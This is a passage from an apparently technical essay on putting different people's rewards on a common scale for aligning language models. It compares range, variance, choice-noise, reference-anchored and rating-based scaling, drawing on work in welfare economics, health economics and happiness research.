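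On this scale Ana values A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 1. Leximin picks B. The sum rule picked C on the original rewards but now ties A with C, because scaling removed the difference between Ben's range of 2.5 and Ana's of 2.

Since the two extremes fix the whole scale, adding a response that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the developer adds a response that Ana values at 0 and Ben at −10. Ben's scaled values for A, B and C rise to 0.8, 0.88 and 1, while Ana's stay the same, and leximin switches to A. Ben loses priority because he strongly dislikes a response that would not have been chosen anyway. Dhillon and Mertens accept this dependence so that they can base comparisons between people on preferences alone.

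Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, raise a different objection. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they expect their arguments to apply to comparisons between people too. In their example, Sophie gives 1 per cent credence to a theory that forbids lying absolutely and 99 per cent to a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. If both theories are scaled to the same range, a lie is as bad on the first theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the second. Sophie should then refuse to lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001 per cent.

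The absolutist theory has this power because it puts almost every option at one end of its scale or the other. Utilitarianism has a few extreme outcomes, which leave most everyday options close together on its scale. A user who finds every response from an assistant either perfect or useless is like the absolutist. If the developer adds up range-scaled values, that user will sway far more decisions than someone who reserves the extremes for rare cases.

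### The same spread for everyone

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors recommend dividing instead by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which depends on all the options. They want every party to have an equal say, and they offer two ways to make this precise.

One is geometric. A party that is indifferent between all $n$ responses has no influence on a sum. If we treat a party's $n$ rewards as the coordinates of a point, the points for indifferent parties form a straight line, on which all coordinates are equal. The distance from a party's point to that line is

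$$\sqrt{\sum_{y}\big(r_i(y)-\mu_i\big)^2}=\sqrt{n}\,\sigma_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the party's average reward. Giving every party the same distance from indifference therefore means giving it the same standard deviation. The result depends on how one measures distance. Taking the largest difference in any single coordinate leads back to equal ranges, and adding up the absolute differences leads to equal average distances from the median. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors concede that the usual straight-line distance isn't obviously the right one.

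Their other argument borrows the idea of voting power, which they measure by how much better, by a party's own standards, we should expect the chosen option to become if we increase that party's weight very slightly. They prove that variance scaling is the only method that makes this improvement equal for every party. If we count only the chance of changing the decision, and ignore how much the change matters to the party, we should instead equalise the average gap between pairs of options. They prefer variance scaling because it is the only method that both arguments support. The matter is not settled, however, and a collaborator writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that their joint search for a principled method failed "in a certain sense".

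With three equally likely responses, Ana's rewards become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and Ben's become −1.14, −0.16 and 1.30. On these equal spreads, the sum rule picks A, with a total of 0.09 to 0.07 for C. It picks C on the original rewards and ties A with C on equal ranges. Max-min picks B in all three cases, but only because B is a good compromise and the scaled units differ little from the original ones.

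The standard deviation also depends on which choices the developer includes. A narrow method scales each party's rewards separately for every decision, while a broad method uses one scale for all the decisions a party might face. When a decision has only two options, a narrow method puts the same gap between them for every party. Adding up the scaled values then amounts to a majority vote, which can favor A over B, B over C and C over A. A narrow method also treats every decision as equally important to a party, so Ben's preference between two recipes would count as much as his preference between two answers about his medication.

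Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore favour the broad version, weighting the decisions by how likely each was at the outset, though they admit it is harder to use. For a language model, one natural weighting would combine the prompts people usually send with the responses the reference policy usually gives. Gibberish would then hardly affect the unit, because the reference policy almost never produces it.

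Standard training methods already scale rewards narrowly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, replace these figures with running statistics for each group of users $p$:

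$$\tilde A^{\,p}=\frac{R-\mu_p}{\sigma_p+\epsilon}.$$

Here $R$ is the reward of a new response, $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of all earlier rewards for the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In one test, a model picked which of four films a person would watch next. It was right 65.77 per cent of the time after this training and 63.79 per cent after ordinary GRPO.

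Their purpose is personalisation, so the model can give each group different responses and nobody has to decide which group is worse off. The same formula would hide which group is worst served, because it turns every group's average reward into zero, including the averages of about 0.8 for a majority group and 0.3 for a minority group in their illustration. An egalitarian developer could keep the division by $\sigma_p$ but measure rewards from a reference response instead of the group's average.

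Another drawback of running statistics is that the unit changes as the model improves. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by normalising with frozen reference statistics. It combines qualities of medical answers, such as correctness and formatting, but a developer could freeze each party's unit in the same way.

### Equal say and unequal stakes

Suppose Ben mostly asks the assistant about his dialysis and Ana mostly asks it about pub quizzes. Ben has more at stake in almost every answer, and scaling by range or by variance removes that difference. The broad version lets Ben's medical questions count for more than his questions about recipes, but it still makes his total variation equal to Ana's.

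Defenders of scaling can reply that it prevents takeover by a "utility monster", the philosophers' term for someone whose preferences are so strong that a sum of utilities always favours them. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors suggest that it might be fair to dampen such a person's numbers even if they are accurate. They distinguish this claim about fairness from the claim that everyone's stakes really are equal, and from the claim that there is no fact about whose stakes are larger and people need a common scale just to reach an agreement. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how stakes really compare.

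The reply is reasonable for the sum rule but not for max-min. Both equal-say arguments measure a party's influence on a sum, where a longer scale means more influence. Under max-min, compressing Ben's gains to a quarter of their size let him decide the outcome, so equal spreads don't guarantee equal say. Max-min also depends on a factual claim about who is worse off, and a fair distribution of influence is not evidence for that claim.

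Scaling by range or variance is still a reasonable guess when a developer has no evidence about stakes. It is more reliable for large groups who use an assistant for similar purposes than for two individuals, and it is least reliable for people who hardly care. If Ana values three responses at 0.02, 0.01 and 0, range scaling stretches them to 1, 0.5 and 0. If those small differences are only estimation errors, the developer will be balancing Ben's interests against noise. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors leave a completely indifferent party unscaled, but they stretch a nearly indifferent one to the full scale.

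### Choice noise as the unit

Developers who use the Bradley–Terry model already measure rewards in units of choice noise, usually without discussing it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), for example, sets the spread of every annotator's noise to 1 "for simplicity". If the spread of party $i$'s noise is really $s_i$, the party's fitted reward is its utility $u_i$ divided by $s_i$, plus an unknown constant, so a more consistent party appears to care more. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out, someone who picks the better option 90 per cent of the time would pick it only 75 per cent of the time with twice the noise. The fitted difference in reward between the two options would fall from 2.2 to 1.1, as if that person had half as much at stake.

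DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, adds a second source of confusion. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that the method's single scale setting is a ratio $\lambda/s$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the KL penalty and $s$ is the spread of the noise. A developer can convert the results into units of noise only after fixing how the reward relates to the penalty. If Ana's and Ben's models were trained with different settings, that difference alone may give their implied rewards different scales.

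Francis Edgeworth proposed using people's limited powers of discrimination as a unit in 1881, when he wrote that "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Psychologists call the smallest difference a person can reliably detect a just-noticeable difference, and usually take "reliably" to mean 75 per cent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 75 per cent chance of picking the better response corresponds to a utility gap of $s_i\ln 3$, or about 1.1 times the spread of the noise. Setting $s_i=1$ for everyone therefore makes everyone's just-noticeable difference equal, as Edgeworth proposed.

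Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, give this proposal a modern defence. They assume that a person prefers one bundle of goods to another only if the difference in utility exceeds a threshold $\delta_i$. They then impose a condition called Consistency. When a change affects only one person's bundle, society should prefer the change exactly when that person does, and should be indifferent when that person can't tell the difference. One noticeable step for Ana then counts as one noticeable step for society, and so does one for Ben. Going from one allocation to another, one person and one step at a time, leads to a weighted sum:

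$$u_0(x)=c+\sum_i\frac{\delta_0}{\delta_i}\,u_i(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is person $i$'s bundle, $\delta_0$ is society's own threshold and $c$ is a constant. The formula holds exactly for allocations that lie whole numbers of steps apart. People who notice smaller differences get more weight.

This often matches ordinary moral judgement. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres and every step between the car and the office, while a healthy colleague may notice neither, so the reserved parking space should go to the disabled driver. Argenziano and Gilboa discuss wine as an obvious counterexample. A connoisseur can tell many more wines apart than a beginner, so the rule gives the connoisseur the better bottle. They reply that the beginner could learn to appreciate good wine by drinking it, and that a model covering several periods would take this into account. Their reply helps with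 wine, but not with cases where the person who notices fewer differences has the most to lose. For example, an experienced programmer can tell safe code from unsafe code, but a beginner who can't may be the one who loses their data.

Even if we accept Consistency, the theorem gives limited support to an egalitarian developer. It lets us compare people's gains but not their levels, so the developer would need another way to set the zero. Argenziano and Gilboa count it as an advantage that they need not assume "misery" or "bliss" means the same for everyone. Consistency also applies only when a change affects one person, whereas a shared response affects both Ana and Ben.

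Under max-min, measuring stakes by noise can reward carelessness. Suppose Ben chooses with four times as much noise as Ana. He then chooses C over no answer 71 per cent of the time instead of 97, his fitted gains shrink to a quarter of their size, and max-min on gains picks C, his favourite. In *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (2016), an earlier version of their paper, Argenziano and Gilboa observe that people who pretend to be less sensitive than they are only lower their own weight, but this is true of a sum and not of max-min.

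Some of the models Liu and colleagues describe let an annotator's noise vary with the type of prompt, since a person may be reliable on one topic and not on another. If so, the unit implied by a single noise level changes between topics, even for one person.

### Two references with agreed values

A developer can instead choose two outcomes, a bad one $b$ and a good one $g$, and give them the values 0 and 1 on everyone's scale:

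$$\tilde u_i(y)=\frac{u_i(y)-u_i(b)}{u_i(g)-u_i(b)}.$$

*Fair Utilitarianism* describes zero-to-one scaling as assigning one to a "good" option and zero to a "bad" option, generally the best and the worst. Using the same two outcomes for everyone prevents a new response from changing anyone's unit.

To place another response on the scale, the developer asks the person to choose between that response and a lottery that gives $g$ with probability $p$ and $b$ otherwise. If the person maximises expected utility, the response's value is the $p$ at which they are indifferent. A careless person switches to the lottery less sharply as $p$ rises, but if their errors are equally likely in both directions, they still choose each option half the time at the same $p$. Carelessness therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not compress the scale.

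Health economists have used this approach for decades to compare treatments. They measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, where a year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. *Incorporating equity in economic evaluations* gives the example of a state with reduced health in every area covered by a standard questionnaire. British valuations put this state at 0.516, so a year in it counts as about half a year in full health.

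One way to obtain such values is the standard gamble. The interviewer asks people to imagine living with an illness for the rest of their lives, then offers a treatment that brings full health with probability $p$ and immediate death otherwise. Someone who is indifferent between the two at $p = 0.8$ values the illness at 0.8. The time trade-off replaces the risk with a shorter life. Someone who finds ten years with the illness as good as seven years in full health values the illness at 0.7. The answers also depend on people's attitudes to risk and time. People who dislike risk want a high chance of success before accepting the gamble, which raises their values. People who care little about the distant future give up later years easily, which lowers their values in the time trade-off.

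Some people consider certain states worse than being dead, and for these the interviewer has to change the question. In the standard gamble, the choice is now between certain death and a treatment that leads to full health with probability $p$ and to the bad state otherwise. At the point of indifference,

$$0=p\cdot 1+(1-p)\,\tilde u,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde u=-\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Someone who is indifferent at 90 per cent gives the state a value of −9. A few such answers can dominate an average, so researchers often rescale negative values to stop at −1. A common version of the time trade-off avoids extreme values by adding ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. If someone judges the twenty years to be as good as four years in full health, then $10+10\tilde u=4$ and the state is worth −0.6. The lowest answer is zero years, which gives −1. This floor depends on the number of healthy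 years in the question, not on how bad the state is, and a max-min rule would be sensitive to it.

All these answers compare one person's prospects with that same person's other prospects, so none of them can show that the step from dead to full health is worth as much to Ana as it is to Ben. Schneider and van Hout explain that health economists treat the step as equal for everyone out of a concern for fairness, and argue that this fails to make people's values comparable. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* (Jakubczyk, 2022) shows that treating the step as equal gives extra influence to people who care more about quality of life than about its length. If one person values life with chronic pain at 0.2 and another at 0.8, a cure is worth 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second, so the first person contributes four times as much to the average value of a cure.

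Jakubczyk proposes giving everyone's largest possible health gain the same value, whether in length or quality of life. For someone who puts the worst state at −0.6, the largest gain is 1.6, so the proposal would divide all that person's values by 1.6. This is close to range scaling and faces the same objection about stakes. A public health service can defend the usual assumption as a commitment to valuing everyone's life equally, however attached they are to it, but that is an ethical stipulation that no survey could confirm.

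A developer might set no answer at 0 and a human specialist's answer at 1. Lottery questions are tiring, but people would not need to answer one for every response. *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool* describes a similar method for health, in which people first compare aspects of health with one another, and a separate anchoring step then places the results between dead and full health.

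If annotators compare both references with the other responses, the developer may not need lotteries. Choice noise divides all of an annotator's fitted gaps by the same $s_i$, so it cancels in the ratio of two gaps. Suppose the specialist's answer is worth 4 more than no answer to both Ana and Ben, and Ben chooses with four times Ana's noise. Ana's fitted gains from the three responses are 3, 2 and 1, and her fitted gain from the specialist's answer is 4. Ben's fitted gains from the responses are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.875, and his fitted gain from the specialist's answer is 1. Dividing by the gain from the specialist's answer gives Ana 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and Ben 0.25, 0.5 and 0.875, and max-min picks B again.

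This shortcut assumes that the choice model also holds for the references. Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008), in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*, warn that some people's choices between living states and death violate the model's assumptions, which puts death in the wrong place on the scale. Someone who would choose any response over no answer causes a similar problem. The fitted distance to no answer grows without limit, so all the other values crowd towards 1 and the person looks well served whatever the developer picks.

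The larger risk is that the difference between the references matters more to some people than to others. Suppose the specialist's answer is worth 4 to Ana, who has a doctor she can call, but 10 to Ben, who doesn't. The anchored gains for A, B and C are then 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for Ana and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.35 for Ben. Max-min picks C, although B is the right choice on the true scale. Ben has so much to gain from a specialist that everything the assistant offers him looks poor by comparison. The developer would need references whose difference matters about equally to both of them, and can justify a particular pair only by knowing their circumstances.

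## Collect absolute ratings and Likert scores

Suitable pairs of references are hard to find. It is easier to ask people to rate each response on its own. Unlike comparisons, these absolute ratings can show that Ana likes every response and Ben likes none, provided they use the scale in the same way.

### What each question can anchor

| Question | What it can anchor | What raters would have to share |
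|---|---|---|
| Slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" | Zero and unit | The meaning of both ends, and equal steps between them |
| Likert scale of quality | Zero and unit | The meaning of at least two category boundaries |
| Graded comparison ("slightly better", "much better") | Unit only | The size of gap that counts as "much better" |
| Yes or no: "Is this answer acceptable?" | Zero only | The standard for "acceptable" |

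A slider immediately gives the developer a number for each response. But the label "Perfect" prompts people to imagine the best possible answer, so those who can imagine better answers will look worse served. The 0-to-1 method that Hausman criticised has the same problem.

A Likert scale is a short row of ordered, labelled categories. We can suppose that Ben ticks 4 when his reward, plus some noise, falls between his personal boundaries for that category. If one boundary means the same for Ana and Ben, it gives them a common zero, and a second shared boundary gives them a common unit. Averaging the category numbers also assumes that all the steps between neighbouring categories are equal.

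Graded comparisons record how large a preference is. A simple model says that party $i$ calls $y$ "much better" than $y'$ when the reward gap plus noise exceeds a cut-off $t_i$:

$$P_i(y \text{ much better than } y'\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i(x,y)-r_i(x,y')-t_i}{s_i}\right),$$

where $s_i$ is the spread of the party's noise. Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, so however many grades the developer offers, the answers contain no zero. They do offer an alternative to choice noise as a unit. Dividing Ben's reward gaps by $t_i$ cancels $s_i$, so carelessness no longer shrinks his scale, but his unit now depends on how freely he uses the words "much better".

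### A zero from acceptance

A yes-or-no question supplies the zero that comparisons lack. Suppose party $i$ accepts a response when its reward plus noise exceeds a threshold $\theta_i(x)$. If the noise has the same bell-like shape as in the Bradley–Terry model, with spread $s_i$ when people judge acceptability, then

$$P_i(\text{accept } y\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i(x,y)-\theta_i(x)}{s_i}\right).$$

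The data determine how far a response is above or below the threshold, $r_i(x,y)-\theta_i(x)$, and the developer can use this distance as the anchored reward.

The comparisons already give the reward gaps between responses, so in principle the developer needs acceptance labels for only one response to each prompt. With the earlier example's thresholds of 0.5 for Ana and 2 for Ben, and $s_i=1$, Ana accepts response B 62 per cent of the time and Ben accepts it 27 per cent of the time. The log-odds of these rates, 0.5 and −1, are B's anchored rewards. Adding the known gaps gives the same values for A and C as before, so max-min picks C. If the fitting procedure had made all of Ben's rewards 2 higher, his threshold would also have been 2 higher, and max-min would still pick C.

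If Ana and Ben stand for two groups, and 100 members of each group label response B, the standard error of one group's zero relative to the other's is about 0.3. An error of 0.5 in the wrong direction would switch the choice from C to B, so the developer would get the wrong response about one time in twenty.

The noise in acceptance judgements may differ from the noise in comparisons. Labelling a second response makes it possible to measure the difference, because the gap between the two responses' log-odds of acceptance equals their reward gap divided by $s_i$. When the acceptance rate is near one half, $s_i$ hardly affects the estimated zero, so borderline responses are the most useful to label. These labels still don't make Ana's threshold equivalent to Ben's.

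Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, already trains models on single responses marked desirable or undesirable rather than on pairs. It measures each response's implied reward from a reference point, which estimates how far the current policy has moved from the reference policy. This point changes during training and does not represent anyone's standard of acceptability, so it cannot serve as a common zero for Ana and Ben.

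### Ratings that train well may not be comparable

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) is the best-known collection of individual ratings. In it, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on subjects they chose. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number, so that earlier scores would not influence later ones. The dataset contains 68,371 scored responses, each linked to a profile of the person who gave the score.

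Collecting absolute ratings comes close to asking people how well an assistant served them. But suppose Ana's average score is 70 and Ben's is 55. Ben may have received worse answers, asked harder questions or rated more strictly, and we can't tell which from the averages alone. Kirk and colleagues concede that slider scores carry "less interpersonal comparability than ordinal preferences".

They nevertheless use average scores to measure welfare, in a way that avoids part of the problem. In one experiment they let a sample of participants choose a model, then measured how well it suited other people. Models chosen by 100 white Americans tended to suit the US population as a whole better than models chosen by a representative sample of 100 Americans, but suited non-white Americans worse. Strict marking by non-white participants could not produce this second finding, because the comparison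 is between the same group's scores under different models. Applying max-min would require knowing whether non-white participants were worse off than white participants under the same model, and differences in strictness would affect that comparison.

The same distinction applies to fine-tuning on ratings, since a person's strict scoring need not harm a model trained only for them. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses PRISM's ratings in experiments on personalised fine-tuning, but success there would not show that one person's 60 equals another's.

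*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both questions. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five prompt–response pairs on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. The pairs came from a shared pool of 1,761, and all participants used a five-point agreement scale with written definitions of each quality.

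Groups still differed in their ratings. Men rated responses as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44 per cent higher for emotional awareness than white participants did, and participants aged 51 to 60 rated them 40.6 per cent lower for helpfulness than younger participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered categories, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating, not in the rating itself. Taken at face value, the last difference would make people aged 51 to 60 the worst-served age group. They may have found the answers less useful, or they may have judged equally useful answers more strictly. Distinguishing between these explanations requires items that everyone rates and that are equally good for everyone, which the next section discusses.

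For the training experiment, Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on the toxicity ratings with DPO and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Training on the five-point ratings reduced toxicity scores by 0.242. Merging the categories into three gave a reduction of 0.225, and dropping the neutral answers and merging the rest into two gave 0.198. The five-point reduction was therefore about 22 per cent larger than the binary one. Nobody in the study answered a binary question, since the coarser data came from the same five-point answers. The experiment therefore measures what a developer loses by discarding detail, and can't show whether people share a standard for yes and no.

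### When ratings and comparisons disagree

A developer who takes the zero point from ratings and the gaps between rewards from comparisons assumes that both measure the same thing. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this with 500 pairs of responses from a small language model. One pool of 13 crowdworkers rated each response separately from 1 to 7, and a different pool of 13 compared the pairs. The researchers combined three people's judgements for each rating and each comparison, then used the ratings to order the responses in each pair. This order conflicted with the one from the comparisons in about 59 per cent of pairs.

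Most of these conflicts involved a tie on one side. The ratings and comparisons favoured different responses in only 14.2 per cent of all pairs, though this was about a third of the pairs in which both methods produced a winner. Bansal and colleagues also checked how well one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side was a tie, and found 62.7 per cent agreement. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons in the same way gives about 63 per cent. Much of the conflict may therefore be ordinary disagreement between people, although combining three judgements on each side should have reduced it.

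Disagreement between people can't fully explain this, because GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and comparisons of about 42,000 pairs were inconsistent 58 per cent of the time. Outright reversals were again much rarer, at about 9 per cent. The human annotators' explanations suggest that rating and comparing draw attention to different qualities. In one case, people comparing two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those rating them separately marked the dense one down for not following the instructions.

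Whether people rated or compared responses also affected which training data looked better. The researchers trained reward models on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings or comparisons, then used each model to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged by comparison, the responses picked with comparison data beat a reference model's 45.1 per cent of the time, against 39.2 per cent for those picked with rating data and 33.9 per cent for randomly sampled ones. When people judged by rating, both kinds of training data improved the win rate by 4 to 5 points. Evaluating with the same kind of feedback used for training can therefore make that kind look better than it is.

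Under max-min aggregation, conflicts between ratings and comparisons over nearly equal responses matter less than an error in the overall reward level. Ratings can set that level, while comparisons can separate responses that a seven-point scale records as ties. But if raters penalise a fault that people comparing responses overlook, the level and the gaps between responses measure different qualities, and their sum has no clear meaning.

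### The dispute over average happiness

Economists have argued about similar ratings for decades. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, they largely stopped measuring feelings when "utility" came to mean preferences, and interest returned only in the 1970s. In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue against the common practice of using such data to decide which of two groups is happier on average.

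Suppose a survey offers three answers: "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Everyone who chooses the lowest answer is below some level of happiness, but the survey doesn't show how far below. A few of them could be miserable enough to pull their group's average below any other group's. Without assumptions about the distribution, we can rule this out only if nobody in the happier group chooses the lowest answer, nobody in the other group chooses the highest, and the share of the happier group choosing the highest is at least as large as the share of the other group choosing the middle one. Bond and Lang found no real comparison that met these conditions.

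Researchers usually assume instead that happiness has a normal distribution within each group. Even then, the ranking of the averages is secure only if the groups have exactly the same spread. Suppose one group has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Replacing each person's happiness $h$ by $e^{ch}$, with $c>0$, keeps everyone in the same order and the same survey category, provided the boundaries move too. The new averages are

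$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{ch}\big]=e^{\,c\mu+c^2\sigma^2/2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's original average and standard deviation. With $c=0.5$ the averages become 1.87 and 1.98, so the second group is now ahead. The transformation stretches the top of the scale, where the more varied group has more people. In the article's empirical companion, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* (2018), Bond and Lang use transformations of this family to reverse nine prominent findings, including results about marriage, disability and national income.

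The main empirical reply is that people's ratings predict later events too well to be arbitrary. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used about 700,000 observations from long-running surveys in Britain, Germany and Australia to relate people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health to whether they moved, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital the next year. In 9 of 12 cases, a single satisfaction number predicted the event better than a set of variables including income, education and family circumstances. Each extra point of satisfaction also went with a roughly constant fall in the chance of leaving, which suggests that the steps on the scale are close to equal.

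*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) later measured the steps more directly. In the 2026 version of the study, people in Britain and the United States rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then placed the eleven answers along a line to show how far apart they had meant them to be. Kaiser and Lepinteur scored the unevenness of the spacing from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a scale with a single jump. The average was 0.174 among the 883 people who passed the checks, after adjustments for effort and for people who said they had wanted equal steps. They call this mildly non-linear, but it means that the gaps between answers, which average 10 per cent of the range, have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

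They then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers. About 60 per cent of the estimates can change sign if any increasing transformation of the scale is allowed. If departures from equal steps are no larger than those they measured, about 25 per cent can change sign, but almost none of the papers' statistically significant main findings do. The relative sizes of effects, such as the effect of unemployment compared with that of income, were much less stable.

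### The part that matters for max-min

The dispute is about both the shape of the scale and whether people share it. As the earlier square-root example showed, shape matters to max-min when the developer compares averages over prompts. Suppose Ana gives 5 on 55 per cent of prompts and 1 on the rest, while Ben always gives 3. With equal steps, Ana averages 3.2 and Ben 3, so Ben is worse off. If the four steps instead cover 35, 25, 25 and 15 per cent of the range, Ana averages 0.55 of the full scale and Ben 0.60, so Ana is worse off. Those steps score 0.16 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, which is ordinary for a survey scale, so ordinary unevenness can change who is worse off when averages are close and one person's ratings vary much more than the other's.

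The developer can avoid this problem by comparing each party's median or a low percentile, because a transformation that applies to everyone leaves the order of these values unchanged. A low percentile also suits an egalitarian who worries about each party's worst answers. But if Ben writes 3 where Ana would write 4, no choice of average or percentile will help. Max-min depends on a shared scale even for one response to one prompt, where the shape of the scale doesn't matter.

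The evidence that people's ratings predict their actions gives much weaker support on this point. For their main estimates, Kaiser and Oswald follow the same people over time to see whether someone becomes more likely to leave when their satisfaction falls below its usual level. A person who always answers two points too low would give the same result as someone who answers accurately. Their simpler graphs, which also compare different people, show a similar pattern, so low ratings have some shared meaning on average, but one group could still rate more strictly than another. In INET Oxford's *Feelings ratings are highly predictive of future behaviour*, Kaiser says a next step for research is to study differences between groups, such as men and women. Kaiser and Lepinteur explicitly set aside comparability between people.

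Bond and Lang tested whether groups report happiness on the same scale. With three possible answers, their method can't distinguish men being happier than women from men having lower standards for saying they are happy. A fourth answer adds a third boundary, which makes a test possible. Bond and Lang set the first two boundaries to 0 and 1 for every group, assumed normal distributions, and checked whether the third fell in the same place. It did not in any case they tested, though this could partly be because the distributions are not normal. Even a match would not be enough for an egalitarian, because fixing two boundaries separately for each group hides any shift or stretch of that group's entire scale, and those differences can change the max-min choice.

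Behaviour might help detect such shifts. If Ben abandons a conversation after giving a 6 as often as Ana does after giving a 4, his 6 may mean what her 4 means. But this inference holds only if giving up is equally bad for both of them. If Ana can call a doctor and Ben can't, Ben may persist with answers that Ana would abandon.

### How to word and build the scale

Labels should describe consequences that people can recognise in their own lives. "I could act on this without looking further" depends less on a rater's private standards than "good" does, and "I would have been better off with no answer" gives the lower part of the scale a definite meaning. It is also easy to tell raters that the steps are equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur gave a random part of one sample that instruction to measure how unevenly the others used the scale. But the instruction addresses only the spacing, and strict raters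 can remain strict while using equal steps.

A midpoint labelled "neutral" is a poor zero, since people may choose it when they are unsure, when good and bad points balance, or when the question doesn't apply. If the developer wants the middle to mean "just acceptable", they should label it that way and add a separate "can't judge" option. Asking the yes-or-no question separately is safer still, because the zero then doesn't depend on how people spread their answers over the other categories.

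Five to seven categories are a reasonable default. Three are too few for Bond and Lang's test, and Ali and colleagues lost some of the training benefit when they merged five categories into two. A finer scale may add little, since Kaiser and Lepinteur found that continuous and discrete questions about life satisfaction led to nearly identical results. More categories would reduce ties, but comparisons already show small differences. The developer should also present responses in the same way throughout. Bansal and colleagues found that rating two responses together implied a different order from rating them separately in 58 per cent of 500 comparisons.

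Ceiling effects occur when many responses receive the highest mark, so the scale can't record further improvement. Bansal and colleagues' human raters gave a large share of responses the top score of 7, even though the model was weak by later standards. Follow-up comparisons can separate the responses at the top. For max-min, crowding at the bottom is more serious, because with a single lowest category, a useless answer and a dangerous one get the same score. Two or three labels below "acceptable" would help identify who is worst served, although raters who know that the lowest score decides the outcome have a reason to exaggerate.

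## Test and correct for differences in scale use

A low rating can come from a poor answer or a strict rater, and it's impossible to tell which from the ratings alone. The low helpfulness ratings that Ali and colleagues got from people aged 51 to 60 could have either cause. The usual remedy is to have everyone rate some of the same things. If two people give different ratings to something that is equally good for both, the difference comes from how they use the scale, and the developer can correct their other ratings for it.

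### Two shared items and a straight line

The simplest model gives each person a shift $a_i$ and a stretch $b_i$:

$$R_i(y)=a_i+b_i\,v_i(y)+\varepsilon_i(y).$$

Here $R_i(y)$ is person $i$'s rating of response $y$, $v_i(y)$ is how good the response is for that person on the common scale, and $\varepsilon_i(y)$ is noise. A strict rater has a low $a_i$, and someone who crowds their ratings together has a small $b_i$.

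To estimate both, the developer needs calibration items that all raters score, and must assume that each item is equally good for every rater. Suppose Ana and Ben rate two such items on a slider from 0 to 100, and the developer gives the worse item a value of 0 and the better one a value of 1. Ignoring noise, a person's rating of the worse item is $a_i$, and the gap between their two ratings is $b_i$. The developer can then convert that person's rating $R_i$ of any other item to a value $v_i=(R_i-a_i)/b_i$.

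| | Weaker item | Better item | $a_i$ | $b_i$ | Rating of a new response | Converted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 30 | 55 | 30 | 25 | 45 | 0.6 |

Ben rated the new response lower than Ana did, but after conversion it serves Ana worse. Max-min on the raw ratings would have wrongly prioritized Ben.

Noise in the ratings considerably weakens this conclusion. If every rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, Ana's converted value has a standard error of about 0.12 and Ben's about 0.25, because his smaller stretch magnifies the errors. The difference of 0.2 between them is then smaller than its standard error of 0.28.

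### Taste or scale use

More ratings would reduce the noise but wouldn't protect the developer from a wrong assumption about the calibration items. Suppose Ben uses the slider exactly as Ana does, with $a_i=40$ and $b_i=50$, but the two items are worth only −0.2 and 0.3 to him. He would rate them 30 and 55, as before. His rating of 45 for the new response would then mean it is worth 0.1 to him, and he would be much worse served than Ana.

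Both accounts of Ben predict the same ratings. In general, suppose an item with common value $w$ is really worth $p_i+q_iw$ to person $i$. Substituting this into the model gives

$$R_i=(a_i+b_ip_i)+b_iq_i\,w+\varepsilon_i.$$

The developer can recover only the combined shift $a_i+b_ip_i$ and the combined stretch $b_iq_i$. Converting a rating with these gives $(v_i-p_i)/q_i$ instead of $v_i$, so Ben's true value of 0.1 becomes 0.6. Adding calibration items of the same kind does not help, because they all lie on the same line.

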